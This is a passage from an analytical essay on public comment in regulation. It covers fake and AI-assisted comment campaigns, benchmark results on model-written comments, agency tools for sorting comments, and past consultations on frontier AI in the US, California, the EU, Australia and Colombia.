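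In *Public Pressure*, Judge-Lord matched millions of comments from 2005 to 2020 with the organisations behind them, using software similar to plagiarism detectors. One hundred organisations, most of them large public interest groups, mobilised more than 80% of the comments. "Astroturf" campaigns, in which a sponsor creates a false appearance of grassroots support, were rare and almost always opposed a large public interest campaign. Industry groups have other ways to reach officials. The American Petroleum Institute used a mass campaign on 0.3% of the rules it lobbied on, compared with 5% for the Pew Charitable Trusts.

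Because of this concentration, the total number of comments is a limited measure of public opinion. Most commenters supported draft rules under President Obama and opposed them under President Trump, which Judge-Lord attributes to the leanings of the groups that mobilised the commenters. The number of letters on a frontier AI rule would likewise depend partly on which organisations made the rule a priority.

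Judge-Lord found little evidence that campaigns directly help a coalition get what it wants. Research assistants scored success from −2 (the rule moved sharply the wrong way for the commenter) to 2 (the rule mostly met the commenter's requests). Comments from organisations with a mass campaign averaged about −0.75, compared with zero for all organisations' comments. Groups may launch campaigns when they already expect to lose, so this gap does not show that campaigns backfire. The sample was also deliberately chosen to favour heavily contested rules.

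Campaigns may influence rules indirectly through Congress. Legislators were more likely to comment on a rule when groups had mobilised the public, and coalitions with more legislators on their side did better. But legislators sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions, so a public interest group that attracts legislators' attention may help its opponents.

### Fabricated comments in 2017

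The best-documented case of fraud involved no advanced AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on a proposal to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. The New York attorney general's office concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of the comments, about four in five, were fake.

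Fake comments supported both sides. More than 8.5 million came from a campaign that the broadband industry funded to back the repeal of net neutrality rules. Marketing firms were supposed to recruit willing people, often by offering prizes, but most of the firms used real people's names and fabricated their consent. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew. A 19-year-old college student used software to submit about 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under invented names.

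The FCC repealed the rules that December, saying it had not relied on comments without substance. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of the repeal in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019). The fakes therefore made the docket nearly useless as a measure of opinion but did less damage to the legal and technical arguments. Unusually, the FCC cited individual comments in its replies, so researchers can check which ones it used. Spangher and colleagues cite earlier research, including a study of this docket, as evidence that agencies can filter out campaign comments.

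Campaign letters were easier to filter when they repeated the same sentences. A language model can vary the wording of each letter enough to defeat a test for shared text. An agency could then group letters by the claims they make, since a thousand rewordings of one complaint need only one answer. Fabricated evidence would be harder to handle. If 50 letters each described a different invented experiment on a frontier model, someone with technical knowledge would have to investigate all 50.

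### AI and local campaigns in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people in Southern California, voted 7 to 5 to reject proposed fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the proposal through CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026).

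Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied; two confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of people who did not recognise their letters could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Several messages that appeared to come from different people also had the same CiviClick address, and one thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency had written.

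It is less clear that AI wrote the emails. CiviClick's chief executive denied it after the newspaper published its story, though he said other campaigns were using the company's AI writing tool. The consultant who ran the campaign credited the platform with changing the outcome of the vote, but consultants have a commercial reason to make such claims. The board was also under pressure from almost 40 local governments that opposed the rules and from a US attorney who had threatened to sue over penalties on gas appliances, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

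The episode is fairly good evidence that a sudden flood of messages can influence a divided board, especially one that includes elected officials, but poor evidence that AI-written text had that effect. There are similar doubts about a campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten residents denied sending emails submitted in their names through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), an opinion piece, calls for a fraud investigation into both campaigns. This would help because investigators could obtain the platforms' records and establish who consented to what. An agency without those records can't distinguish a forged letter from one that the sender has forgotten.

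### What models write when asked to comment

People can also use a language model honestly, to help them understand a proposal and draft a reply. Spangher and colleagues tested how closely model-written answers resemble real comments with DOCKETBench, a benchmark they built from 558 federal dockets. They gave five models the proposed rules and asked how the rules should change. They then split the answers into separate claims and had another model compare these with the claims in real comments.

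Only 18–30% of the models' claims matched a real one. Most of the others addressed the right topic but made a point that no commenter had made. Some of those points might have been useful, since the benchmark measures resemblance to real comments, not quality. The models also spread their attention across 78–99% of the provisions in a proposal, while people concentrated on 46%. The kinds of claim differed too, as the results for GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, show:

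| Share of claims that | Real commenters | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for a provision to be modified | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| Made a procedural argument | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Argued from values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Drew on personal experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Spangher and colleagues recorded whether a model and a real commenter agreed when both addressed the same point. Four of the five models agreed most often with government commenters and the fifth with industry. Four agreed least often with labour unions. Unions' positions were also relatively unpopular with other human commenters, but the models agreed with them even less. The gap was smallest for GPT-5, the most capable model in the test, which agreed with industry 68% of the time and with unions 61%. It might be smaller still for more recent models.

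Telling a model to write as a union representative changed its position much more than its arguments. About three-quarters of real union claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims. Supplying relevant facts helped more than assigning a role, raising GPT-5's match rate from 18.1% to 24.7%. A technician who has watched a safety test fail should therefore give the model the details before asking for a draft. If many people ask for a comment without supplying any information of their own, the docket will fill with polite procedural suggestions and contain less of the experience that officials lack.

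### Software that reads the docket

At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. The Office of Head Start, which runs a federal programme for young children, has posted a repository on its use of language models to analyse comments on a 2024 proposal. Skerry (2026) reports in *Don't Believe the Hype* that the White House Office of Management and Budget has explored using AI to sort comments by topic. Skerry wrote the report for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. The National Student Legal Defense Network says the Education Department also appears to have used AI to review and answer comments, and it sued in October 2025 to make the department disclose the details.

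Other plans go beyond sorting comments. The Transportation Department intends to have Google's Gemini write most of the text of its regulations, according to a ProPublica investigation discussed in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026). The EPA is considering AI to screen scientific studies for quality, though National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) finds that the agency's use of AI lags well behind its announcements. Screening studies could affect disputed science more than sorting comments would, because a tool with a fixed standard might exclude the preprints that much frontier AI research depends on.

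Agencies have told the public little about how they check these tools. In October 2026, the Administrative Conference of the United States began studying how agencies process comments, including with "algorithmic tools", and it is taking submissions until December 28, according to National Law Review's *The Administrative Conference of the United States Seeks Input*.

High average accuracy would not be enough for software that sorts comments. Suppose a docket has 20,000 distinct comments, and five of them point out that a proposed benchmark scores some dangerous models as safe. The software files all five under "general opposition to testing" and sorts everything else correctly. Its accuracy is 99.975%, yet officials miss the most important point in the docket. If they check 500 comments at random, they have about a 12% chance of seeing any of the five.

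An error of this kind could also make a rule vulnerable in court. A summary of the whitefish docket that recorded opposition to high temperatures but left out the suggestion about nitrite would have repeated the FDA's mistake. By contrast, miscounting form letters by several thousand would rarely matter legally. Officials should therefore test a tool by planting rare technical objections in an old docket and counting how many the tool finds. They should also have specialists read every comment that includes data, regardless of how the software classifies it.

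Accuracy can also vary by subject. Spangher and colleagues trained models to match comments with provisions and replies. One model scored 0.69 overall, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false matches. It scored at least 0.73 for four agencies but below 0.1 for six others, including the FDA. The researchers had very few test examples for those six, so the scores are imprecise, and they used a second model to check likely matches. Still, an AI regulator could not assume that a tool validated on aviation comments would recognise an objection about evaluation awareness.

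Courts might require an agency to explain its use of such tools. Skerry cites an argument that the agency would have to describe how it designed and prompted the tool and how staff checked the results, as it would for a mathematical model used to set a standard. That seems reasonable when the tool determines which comments people read, but less necessary when staff read everything and use it only to find duplicates.

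### Should numbers count?

The Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. The legal scholars Epstein, Heidt and Farina call mass comments "effectively, votes" and give them little value, because agencies must decide by reasoned analysis, not majority sentiment. Commenters are also a poor sample of the public, since they choose to take part, usually because an organisation asked them to.

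Judge-Lord replies that officials often have no better information about what people want. Few pollsters ask about the details of a proposed regulation, and a campaign at least shows that some people care enough to act. Officials can also learn from it how much effort an organisation will put into a fight and how widely the conflict might spread. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has taken a middle position, saying that a rough tally of individual comments may indicate public interest and consumers' experiences, but that it must base its decision on the facts and the law.

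The Bureau's position suits frontier AI rules because the number of comments matters for some of the disputed questions and not others. If 200,000 people write that safety tests are unreliable, their letters don't help officials determine whether a model behaves differently in use than in tests, predict capabilities, or measure how closely training computation tracks danger. But 200,000 letters objecting to any risk of mass deaths for commercial gain would be evidence about values, and so about how much risk is acceptable. If the technical evidence supported a threshold of either 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations and the statute allowed both, officials could reasonably cite that objection when choosing the lower, more cautious one.

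Even then, the letters would be better evidence of how strongly some people feel than of how many agree. AI weakens the evidence of strong feeling too, because someone who spends an evening writing a letter shows more concern than someone who clicks a button. If a sponsor's software writes and sends everything, the total mostly reflects the sponsor's budget. The South Coast agency is considering a secure comment portal, which could make impersonation harder. However, identity checks might deter a developer's employee who wants to report a safety problem anonymously. An agency could require identity checks only when counting supporters and opponents, and still accept anonymous evidence, since a test result that others can reproduce does not depend on who sent it.

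## What did past consultations on frontier AI change?

Governments had consulted the public about frontier AI several times by the end of 2025, but none of those consultations clearly shows outside evidence changing a binding rule. One US proposal lapsed before the agency had to respond to commenters. The other consultations produced reports, a roadmap and a voluntary code, and most of the people who wrote them did not say which comments had persuaded them.

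### The Commerce Department's reporting proposal

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from developers of the most powerful models. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) surveyed selected companies in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11. Every quarter, a company would have had to notify BIS if it planned a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or a computing cluster above a certain size within six months. BIS would then have sent questions about safety tests, security and who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the company would have had 30 days to reply. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, noted that BIS could also have asked about other topics, which would have given it very broad power to collect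 information.

BIS invited comments on the thresholds, the quarterly schedule and the storage of sensitive data. The thresholds raised the main scientific question. BIS took the 10²⁶ threshold from the executive order and offered no evidence that models above it were more dangerous. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. Mayer Brown's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Proposal To Require Reporting* (2024) pointed out that BIS proposed raising the minimum networking speed for clusters from the order's 100 gigabits a second to 300. BIS did not explain the increase.

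The proposal did settle one detail of how to count operations. Computers that train AI models mostly multiply two numbers and add a third, and BIS would have counted each multiply-and-add as two operations. Without such a rule, a developer could count it as one and report a run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations as 0.8 × 10²⁶, which is below the threshold.

The public had 30 days to comment. Trade associations focused on the paperwork. BIS had estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, each calculated that this came to about 333 hours for each of 15 companies and called this estimate too low. The Chamber wanted annual reports, and CCIA wanted them once or twice a year.

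Neither group gave its own figure to support this. The Chamber said it had surveyed its members but didn't say how many had replied or how long they expected the work to take, and CCIA cited industry experience. They also divided the 5,000 hours by the largest possible number of companies. If only five had to report, the same total would allow 1,000 hours each. Companies that had answered the January survey could have provided much better evidence by saying how long it took them.

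The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) argued that computation is a poor measure of risk and that BIS should base its thresholds on a model's performance instead. The Center, a think tank, cited a paper by Sara Hooker and draft government guidelines that assess models by their capabilities. It conceded that the link between capability and harm can also be unclear. It did not propose a particular test or passing score, or name a dangerous model that the 10²⁶ threshold would miss. CCIA made a narrower request that officials could have adopted more easily, asking for consistent guidance on measuring computation, based on a method from the Frontier Model Forum, and a list of activities that would not count as training.

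Other groups wanted BIS to collect more information. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024) recommended fuller reports on safety tests, a confidential channel for employees and a registry of large collections of chips. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* also proposed a voluntary channel for company staff and outsiders.

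These filings contain sensible ideas about how to run a reporting system but little data. Topazian and colleagues surveyed 115 former EPA regulators, who, according to Tran and colleagues, valued comments with data and technical recommendations. If BIS's officials had similar preferences, the lack of data would have limited the filings' influence. BIS may have received stronger evidence privately, since it accepted confidential comments as long as the company also filed a public version.

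President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025 (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026), 101 days after the comment period closed. The revocation halted the proposed rulemaking, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*. It also immediately ended the requirement for developers to share safety test results, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). BIS issued no final rule, so it never had to respond to the comments.

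This outcome came about because the new president did not want the rule, not because of the comments or any legal requirement. BIS had based the proposal on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president gather information about industries important to national defence, and that statute was still in force. Legislators have since put the 10²⁶ threshold into state laws and the FRONTIER Act bill, but no federal agency has had to publish a reply to the Center's objection.

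### The NTIA request on open model weights

Biden's order also told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department, to study models whose developers publish the weights. Anyone with the weights can run the model, modify it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the weights once they are published. Experts disagreed about how much this adds to the danger from closed models and information already on the internet, so they also disagreed about whether the government should restrict publication.

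NTIA took comments from February to March 27, 2024. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) counted 326, of which 241, or 74%, came from individuals. Another 30 came from companies, 25 from universities and research groups, 17 from nonprofits and nine from trade associations. NTIA asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Eighty-one of the individuals were anonymous, and this group strongly supported open models. Some gave a profession, such as artist or systems engineer, but that helps an official only a little in judging a technical claim.

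In its July 2024 report, NTIA recommended against restricting open weights for the time being. It wanted the government to collect evidence, test models and prepare to act if the risks grew. NTIA compared the danger of open models with that of the alternatives, an approach that Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and other researchers had advocated in a paper released during the comment period. The researchers may have influenced the report, but NTIA had already asked for much the same comparison in its questions.

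NTIA published no draft for comment, so nobody can measure what the comments changed. Aaronson and Moreno criticise the agency for mentioning the consultation in its report without showing how the comments affected it. That is slightly harsh, because the report's notes cite individual comments, although a citation is weak evidence of influence. Their better example is a speech by Alan Davidson, who ran NTIA. He said on March 21, six days before the comment period ended, that the agency had "listened to concerns" raised in the consultation, but did not say what they were.

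Supporters of open models got most of what they wanted, so Aaronson and Moreno's evidence shows that NTIA explained itself poorly, not that it ignored the public.

### California's report on frontier AI policy

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a frontier model safety bill, and appointed a group of experts to advise on what to do instead. Among other questions, the group considered how a law should define the models it covers and when it should protect employees who report dangers. The group published a draft report on March 18, 2025 and a final report on June 17.

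In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) made some of the most specific requests. Their evidence was mostly legal. For example, they quoted federal, Illinois and Colorado provisions to show how legislators usually define the dangers that an employee may report. Several requests can be checked against the law firm Covington's summary of the final report, on its blog Inside Global Tech, and against SB 53, which California passed that September.

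The clearest disagreement was over whistleblower protection. The draft recognised that a company can endanger the public without breaking the law. But Weil and colleagues thought its wording might protect employees who reported such dangers only if the company had also broken its own policies. They warned that this would discourage companies from adopting strict policies, since a company without them could not be found in breach. The final report suggested protecting reports on "a broader range of activities" than legal violations, possibly based on whether the employee acted in good faith. SB 53's whistleblower protections do not require a breach of company policy.

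Weil and colleagues got the result they wanted, but their comment may not have caused it. The draft already favoured protecting reports that go beyond legal violations, and SB 53, which they had cited as a good example, already protected reports of "critical risks" in an early version. Their comment may still have helped to keep a bad condition out of the law.

On definitions, LawAI mainly asked for a way to update them. It argued that any numerical threshold would become outdated, and complained that the final version of SB 1047 had allowed adjustments only for inflation. It recommended that a designated agency conduct regular reviews using stated criteria. This closely resembles the yearly review that SB 53 later assigned to the California Department of Technology, and is the best match between LawAI's submission and the law. But the experts' draft had also acknowledged that thresholds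 need updating, so the experts and LawAI may each have influenced legislators.

Other suggestions had less success. SB 53's criteria for the yearly review include close equivalents of the draft's three considerations for choosing a threshold (early notice, ease of measurement and outside verification). Weil and colleagues proposed four more: how closely the threshold tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clear it is and how well it adapts. The law's criteria omit the first two, so a threshold could meet them even after it stopped tracking risk.

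The two texts discuss different "safe harbors", so their recommendations don't conflict. Weil and colleagues had advised against those that shield developers from lawsuits over harm, while the final report recommended them for outside researchers who test models.

The group was only an advisory body and did not have to reply to anyone who commented. A researcher would need its internal drafts or interviews with its members to establish which comments had an effect.

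### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "systemic risk", and requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The hardest scientific questions were which risks every developer of a systemic-risk model should assess and whether outsiders should test the model before release.

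The European Commission's AI Office opened the process in July 2024. It received about 430 submissions to an initial consultation, and nearly 1,000 participants joined the first full meeting that September. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and companies' internal governance. The experts wrote the code themselves and took written comments on drafts published in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Participants had only two weeks to comment on the first draft.

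Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs, while other participants mostly attended large online meetings where they could submit questions and vote for the ones they wanted answered. The Commission said providers had their own workshops because the code was mainly addressed to them, and it promised to give the other participants minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, complained in April 2025 that the workshops gave large technology companies privileged access.

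Consulting providers closely made sense because they know whether a proposed test would fit into a model's development. But outsiders can rarely check a company's claim that a test is impractical. If they get only the minutes afterwards, they cannot question the claim while the chairs are still considering it.

The list of compulsory risks changed substantially. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination to a second, optional list. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that this made protecting fundamental rights voluntary. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the process because the draft neglected threats to reliable information.

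The final code, published in July 2025, partly met these objections. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks and consider threats to fundamental rights when they do so. A developer can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, but only after considering the question.

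Industry did not get everything it wanted either. Technology companies and their associations argued that compulsory outside testing went beyond the Act. The final code kept the requirement. It exempted models about as safe as one already assessed, as well as developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and exceeded the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code.

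The chairs introduced their drafts with notes on their approach and on open questions. The notes were a better explanation than NTIA gave, but they did not connect each change to its evidence. The Commission did not publish the comments on the drafts in a public docket, although some participants released their own. It is therefore hard to say why the chairs removed discrimination from the compulsory list. Providers may have persuaded them in the workshops. The Act also limits systemic risks to those specific to a model's most advanced capabilities, and much simpler software can discriminate too, so the chairs may have accepted a legal argument for the change.

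### Australia and Colombia

Aaronson and Moreno compared NTIA's consultation with two others on AI policy. Neither of those two was limited to frontier models, but the comparison shows that a government can say much more than NTIA did about how it used comments.

| | United States (NTIA) | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to comment | About five weeks | Nine days | About nine weeks |
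| Submissions | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Academics (57.5%) | Individuals (36% of the 447 published) |
| Time from closing date to response | About four months | Six days | Five and a half months |
| Account of how officials used comments | Very little | A general statement | A report linking concerns to actions |

In June 2023, the Australian government published a discussion paper, mainly to ask whether existing laws were enough to control AI or whether risky uses needed new ones. It took written submissions and held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and 11 smaller meetings with 204 in total. During the consultation, a public inquiry reported on Robodebt, a government scheme that had unlawfully used an automated system to pursue welfare recipients for debts. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have made people more willing to take part.

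Companies sent 106 of the published submissions, universities and research groups 66, nonprofits 65 and trade associations 30. These counts come from Aaronson and Moreno's table, which adds up correctly, but their text gives different shares for trade associations and government bodies. They describe who responded in much more detail than what evidence the responses contained, so their study cannot show whether officials dealt well with disputed facts.

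The Australian government's January 2024 interim response summarized the submissions and the government's plans. Many submissions had asked for specialist oversight, and the government set up a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards until September 30. The government also responded to suggestions from several submissions that it identified by name or number, including those of the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual, so readers could trace some ideas from a submission to a decision.

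The consultation's longer-term effect was smaller. In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten compulsory safeguards for high-risk AI, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws.

Colombia's science ministry consulted the public on a draft roadmap for the ethical and sustainable adoption of AI. The draft covered ethics, education, data, new industries, privacy and security, so the consultation had no single scientific dispute to resolve. The ministry released the draft on January 27, 2024, and took comments through an online form from January 29 to February 6. Its announcements on its website and social media did not include the draft, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. Of the 73 people who replied, 42 were academics, 18 came from the private sector and only three represented civil society organisations.

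The ministry published the final roadmap on Monday, February 12, which left its staff only three full working days after the closing date. They could have read 73 forms in that time, but they could hardly have investigated a serious technical objection, consulted other experts and redrafted a chapter.

According to the roadmap, comments, technical suggestions and proposals had improved it. When Aaronson and Moreno asked for details in 2025, the ministry replied that its technical team had carefully analysed the responses and incorporated the relevant ones. Aaronson and Moreno found that the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes that came from the consultation. The consultation may still have led to small changes, but the ministry gave no example.

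### Were policymakers listening?

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments really changed its policies after receiving comments. All three informed people, consulted them and acknowledged their comments. Aaronson and Moreno therefore place them one level below "responsive" on a scale of public participation that runs from informing people to letting them decide.

The study provides strong evidence that the governments made too little effort to reach people. NTIA relied mainly on an official notice and speeches at Washington think tanks. Colombia's ministry posted about its consultation on social media only five days before the deadline. The study's criticism of both countries' explanations is also fair, since neither published an account showing what officials had accepted or rejected and why. In Colombia, the six-day gap supports the stronger conclusion that the consultation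 had little chance of changing the roadmap's main choices, even if the ministry made some corrections.

Aaronson and Moreno's verdict on Australia is harder to defend, because they place it at the same level as the other two even though they report that the government created its expert group in response to submissions. An advisory group is a modest concession and does not settle what the safeguards should be, but it is a change that commenters asked for, with a published reason.

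Low turnout is also poor evidence that officials did not listen. Fewer than one American in a million sent NTIA a comment, but the number of comments matters little for a technical question such as whether open weights help someone make a weapon. Aaronson and Moreno mainly examine whether governments heard citizens' concerns, and a government could listen poorly to citizens and still use technical evidence well.

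We don't know how much the comments influenced NTIA. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of the California group and the EU code. The available documents show when comments arrived and what the final texts recommend, but usually not what officials or experts thought before they read the comments. If NTIA had published a short statement of its initial view and its reasons for keeping or changing it, that would have helped to show whether the comments mattered.

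## Do these procedures inform regulators or harden positions?

Comment procedures often give officials facts and criticisms they would otherwise miss. But agencies make many of their main choices before they publish a proposal, when most outsiders have no formal chance to object. No published study seems to have measured whether a proceeding leaves officials or commenters more attached to the views they started with.

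According to the information thesis, a proceeding gives officials more accurate beliefs about the disputed facts, which can change their decision. According to the hardening thesis, it makes participants more committed to their starting positions, so new evidence moves them less. Both can be true of the same rule. An agency might correct forty details of a reporting form in response to comments, yet become less willing to reconsider its compute threshold after defending it in print.

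Legal scholars more often argue over whether comments influence rules. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) notes that some see public comment as largely for show, with the decision already made, while others think comments do inform rules, even though many affected people never take part. If comment is only for show, it doesn't harden positions either, because it has no effect on anyone's views.

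### What officials learn

Commenters often know things that an agency doesn't, as Ralph Striker did about cement kilns and Anthropic did about how people supervise its agents. The survey by Topazian and colleagues suggests that former EPA regulators valued this kind of material. *How can academic researchers more effectively contribute to environmental toxicology and health* (Meyer, Boxer and colleagues, 2026) cites the same survey in its advice to scientists on how to reach regulators.

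The survey is useful because the respondents had worked on real rules. But they were describing their own past conduct, and few regulators would say they preferred comments without data. Officials can also value a study because it helps them defend a decision they have already made. The answers show what officials think they want from comments, but they don't show that comments changed officials' minds.

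Scientists also produce much of their research in a form that officials can't use. Meyer and colleagues report that the systematic reviews policymakers rely on often include only about 5% of the papers the reviewers first find, and that the rest fail to meet criteria academics often don't know exist. An AI agency could avoid some of this waste by stating in its proposal what a test report must contain, such as the exact model version, the number of attempts and the scoring method.

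Rivals can expose each other's errors only if they take part. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants and found that industry commented on all of them, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half. Where those groups were absent, nobody outside the agency had much reason to challenge industry's figures. The same can happen in a busy docket. When two trade associations divided the Commerce Department's 5,000 reporting hours by the largest possible number of companies, neither had any interest in correcting the other. Frontier AI dockets attract well-funded critics of the industry, so industry's figures should be challenged more often there than in most air pollution dockets, except where the evidence is confidential.

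The duty to answer significant comments makes officials pay attention to objections they might prefer to ignore. The law professor Levin writes that administrative lawyers generally accept this duty as normal, though courts have probably sometimes enforced it in ways that impaired decision-making too much. But an official who drafts a reply to a critic has to find reasons for the existing proposal, and may find them more convincing afterwards. Answering comments could plausibly harden officials' positions in this way, but the docket studies can't detect it because they compare only texts and don't measure beliefs.

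### Commitment before the proposal

*Formal procedures, informal processes, accountability and responsiveness in bureaucratic policy making* (West, 2004) examined how agencies developed 42 rules. The agencies took more than four years on average to prepare a proposal. By then, officials had chosen an approach, commissioned analysis to support it and often negotiated the text with other departments.

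In *Inside the Black Box*, West traces part of the problem to the comment procedure. People can't comment usefully without a specific proposal, so the agency has to make its most important decisions before the formal process begins. Stakeholders often take part informally at this stage, but without the openness of the comment period. Sant’Ambrogio and Staszewski, in *Democratizing Rule Development*, add that this early stage is generally when agencies most need outside information and are most willing to consider alternatives.

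Wagner and her co-authors found that before the EPA proposed an air toxics rule, industry had an average of about 84 recorded informal contacts with the agency, while public interest groups had fewer than one. Some of this difference is reasonable, since plant engineers can tell the EPA what their equipment does. But an agency that hears almost only from one side while it forms its view may later treat the other side's evidence as an obstacle.

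The law lets officials take part in a rulemaking even if they have already expressed strong views on the subject. While the FTC was considering its rule on children's advertising, opponents tried to disqualify the chairman, Michael Pertschuk, because he had criticised such advertising in speeches. In *Association of National Advertisers v. FTC* (1979), the D.C. Circuit let Pertschuk take part. It held that a court should disqualify an official from a rulemaking only on clear and convincing evidence of an "unalterably closed mind" on critical matters. A stricter test would be hard to apply, because officials have to form a view before they can propose anything. They also have a reason to stay close to that view, because under the logical-outgrowth test a large change may require another proposal and comment period.

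Early commitment supports only part of the hardening thesis. It explains why a good study submitted during the comment period may have less effect than the same study sent two years earlier, but it doesn't show that publishing a proposal or reading the replies made officials more certain. An agency that consulted widely beforehand may keep its approach because the comments contain little it hasn't already considered. West also found that officials, whom politicians oversee, can learn from comments whose interests a rule affects and be prompted to accommodate those interests. A proposal can therefore change for political reasons while officials' view of the science stays the same.

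Under the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline, officials might have 60 days to draft a proposal instead of four years. They would have less time to grow attached to it, but also less time to find people outside their usual contacts. The Commerce Department already tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, so its staff would know the developers' scientists better than they know most of the developers' critics. Evidence from earlier requests for information would help correct this imbalance, provided officials read it before choosing a threshold.

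### Comments written for a judge

Some commenters write mainly for a court. *Writing Adverse Comments* (2026), a guide for opponents of deregulation, advises non-litigators to submit comments that will support likely legal challenges. It explains which information is most useful for this and supplies drafting prompts. Industry lawyers have long written comments this way.

Courts seldom consider late objections, so a careful lawyer raises every plausible one in time and avoids concessions the agency could quote in its defence. Suppose a developer's scientists think that 10²⁶ operations is a fair threshold but that the agency has measured it badly. The most informative comment would make both points, but one written for litigation might attack the measurement and omit that the scientists think the threshold is fair.

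This makes the public positions look further apart than the private ones. It is strong evidence that commenters behave strategically, but weak evidence that they come to believe their own filings. Litigation can also improve the information in a docket. A party preparing to sue has good reason to find the calculation a rule depends on, and the agency must then check it or risk losing.

### Too much information

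Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, defines information capture as gaining control over a rule through excessive information and the burden of dealing with it. A well-funded group sends technical comments, follow-up letters and later petitions. The law requires officials to consider all of it, and nothing requires the sender to be brief. Groups with less money can't read everything, so some stop taking part. Officials then hear mostly from the people who produced the material, and the well-funded group can win by exhausting its opponents without persuading them.

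Wagner argues that this can happen without anyone intending it, when every participant is merely being thorough, and that agencies can do it to the public by issuing enormous proposals. It can also happen when officials are determined to resist industry pressure, whereas older theories describe regulators who come to sympathise with the companies they regulate.

Suppose that a frontier AI rule draws 80 long filings, each containing 25 significant points, and that ten officials have 21 working days to deal with them. They would have about 50 minutes to consider and answer each of the 2,000 points. That is enough time to understand most objections, but far too little to rerun a disputed safety test.

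Industry help can take up staff time even when it comes with data. *Vinyl Chloride*, a study of industry influence on assessments of a toxic chemical, quotes Paul Gilman, then science adviser to the head of the EPA. Gilman said in 2002 that working with outside parties on toxicology reviews took staff at least as long as doing the reviews in-house. Those reviews were scientific assessments rather than comment dockets, but both require staff to check material they did not produce.

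The evidence for information capture in AI dockets is thin so far. Tran and colleagues found little sign of it in businesses' citations, but they did not measure how long officials needed to evaluate a comment, and a filing with no citations can still contain many claims. They also note, following the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, that a rule that suits an industry does not prove capture. The industry may have had the better argument. Information capture is a separate problem from hardening, because officials can become overwhelmed without becoming more certain.

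### What tobacco companies did with science

Tobacco regulation offers some of the clearest evidence of strategy, partly because lawsuits made the companies' internal documents public. *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products* (Hemmerich, Klein and Berman, 2017) examines key comments on whether the FDA should restrict e-cigarette flavours, a question the agency raised in its 2014 proposal to regulate e-cigarettes. Opponents of restrictions relied more than supporters did on sources that were not peer-reviewed and on sources with conflicts of interest.

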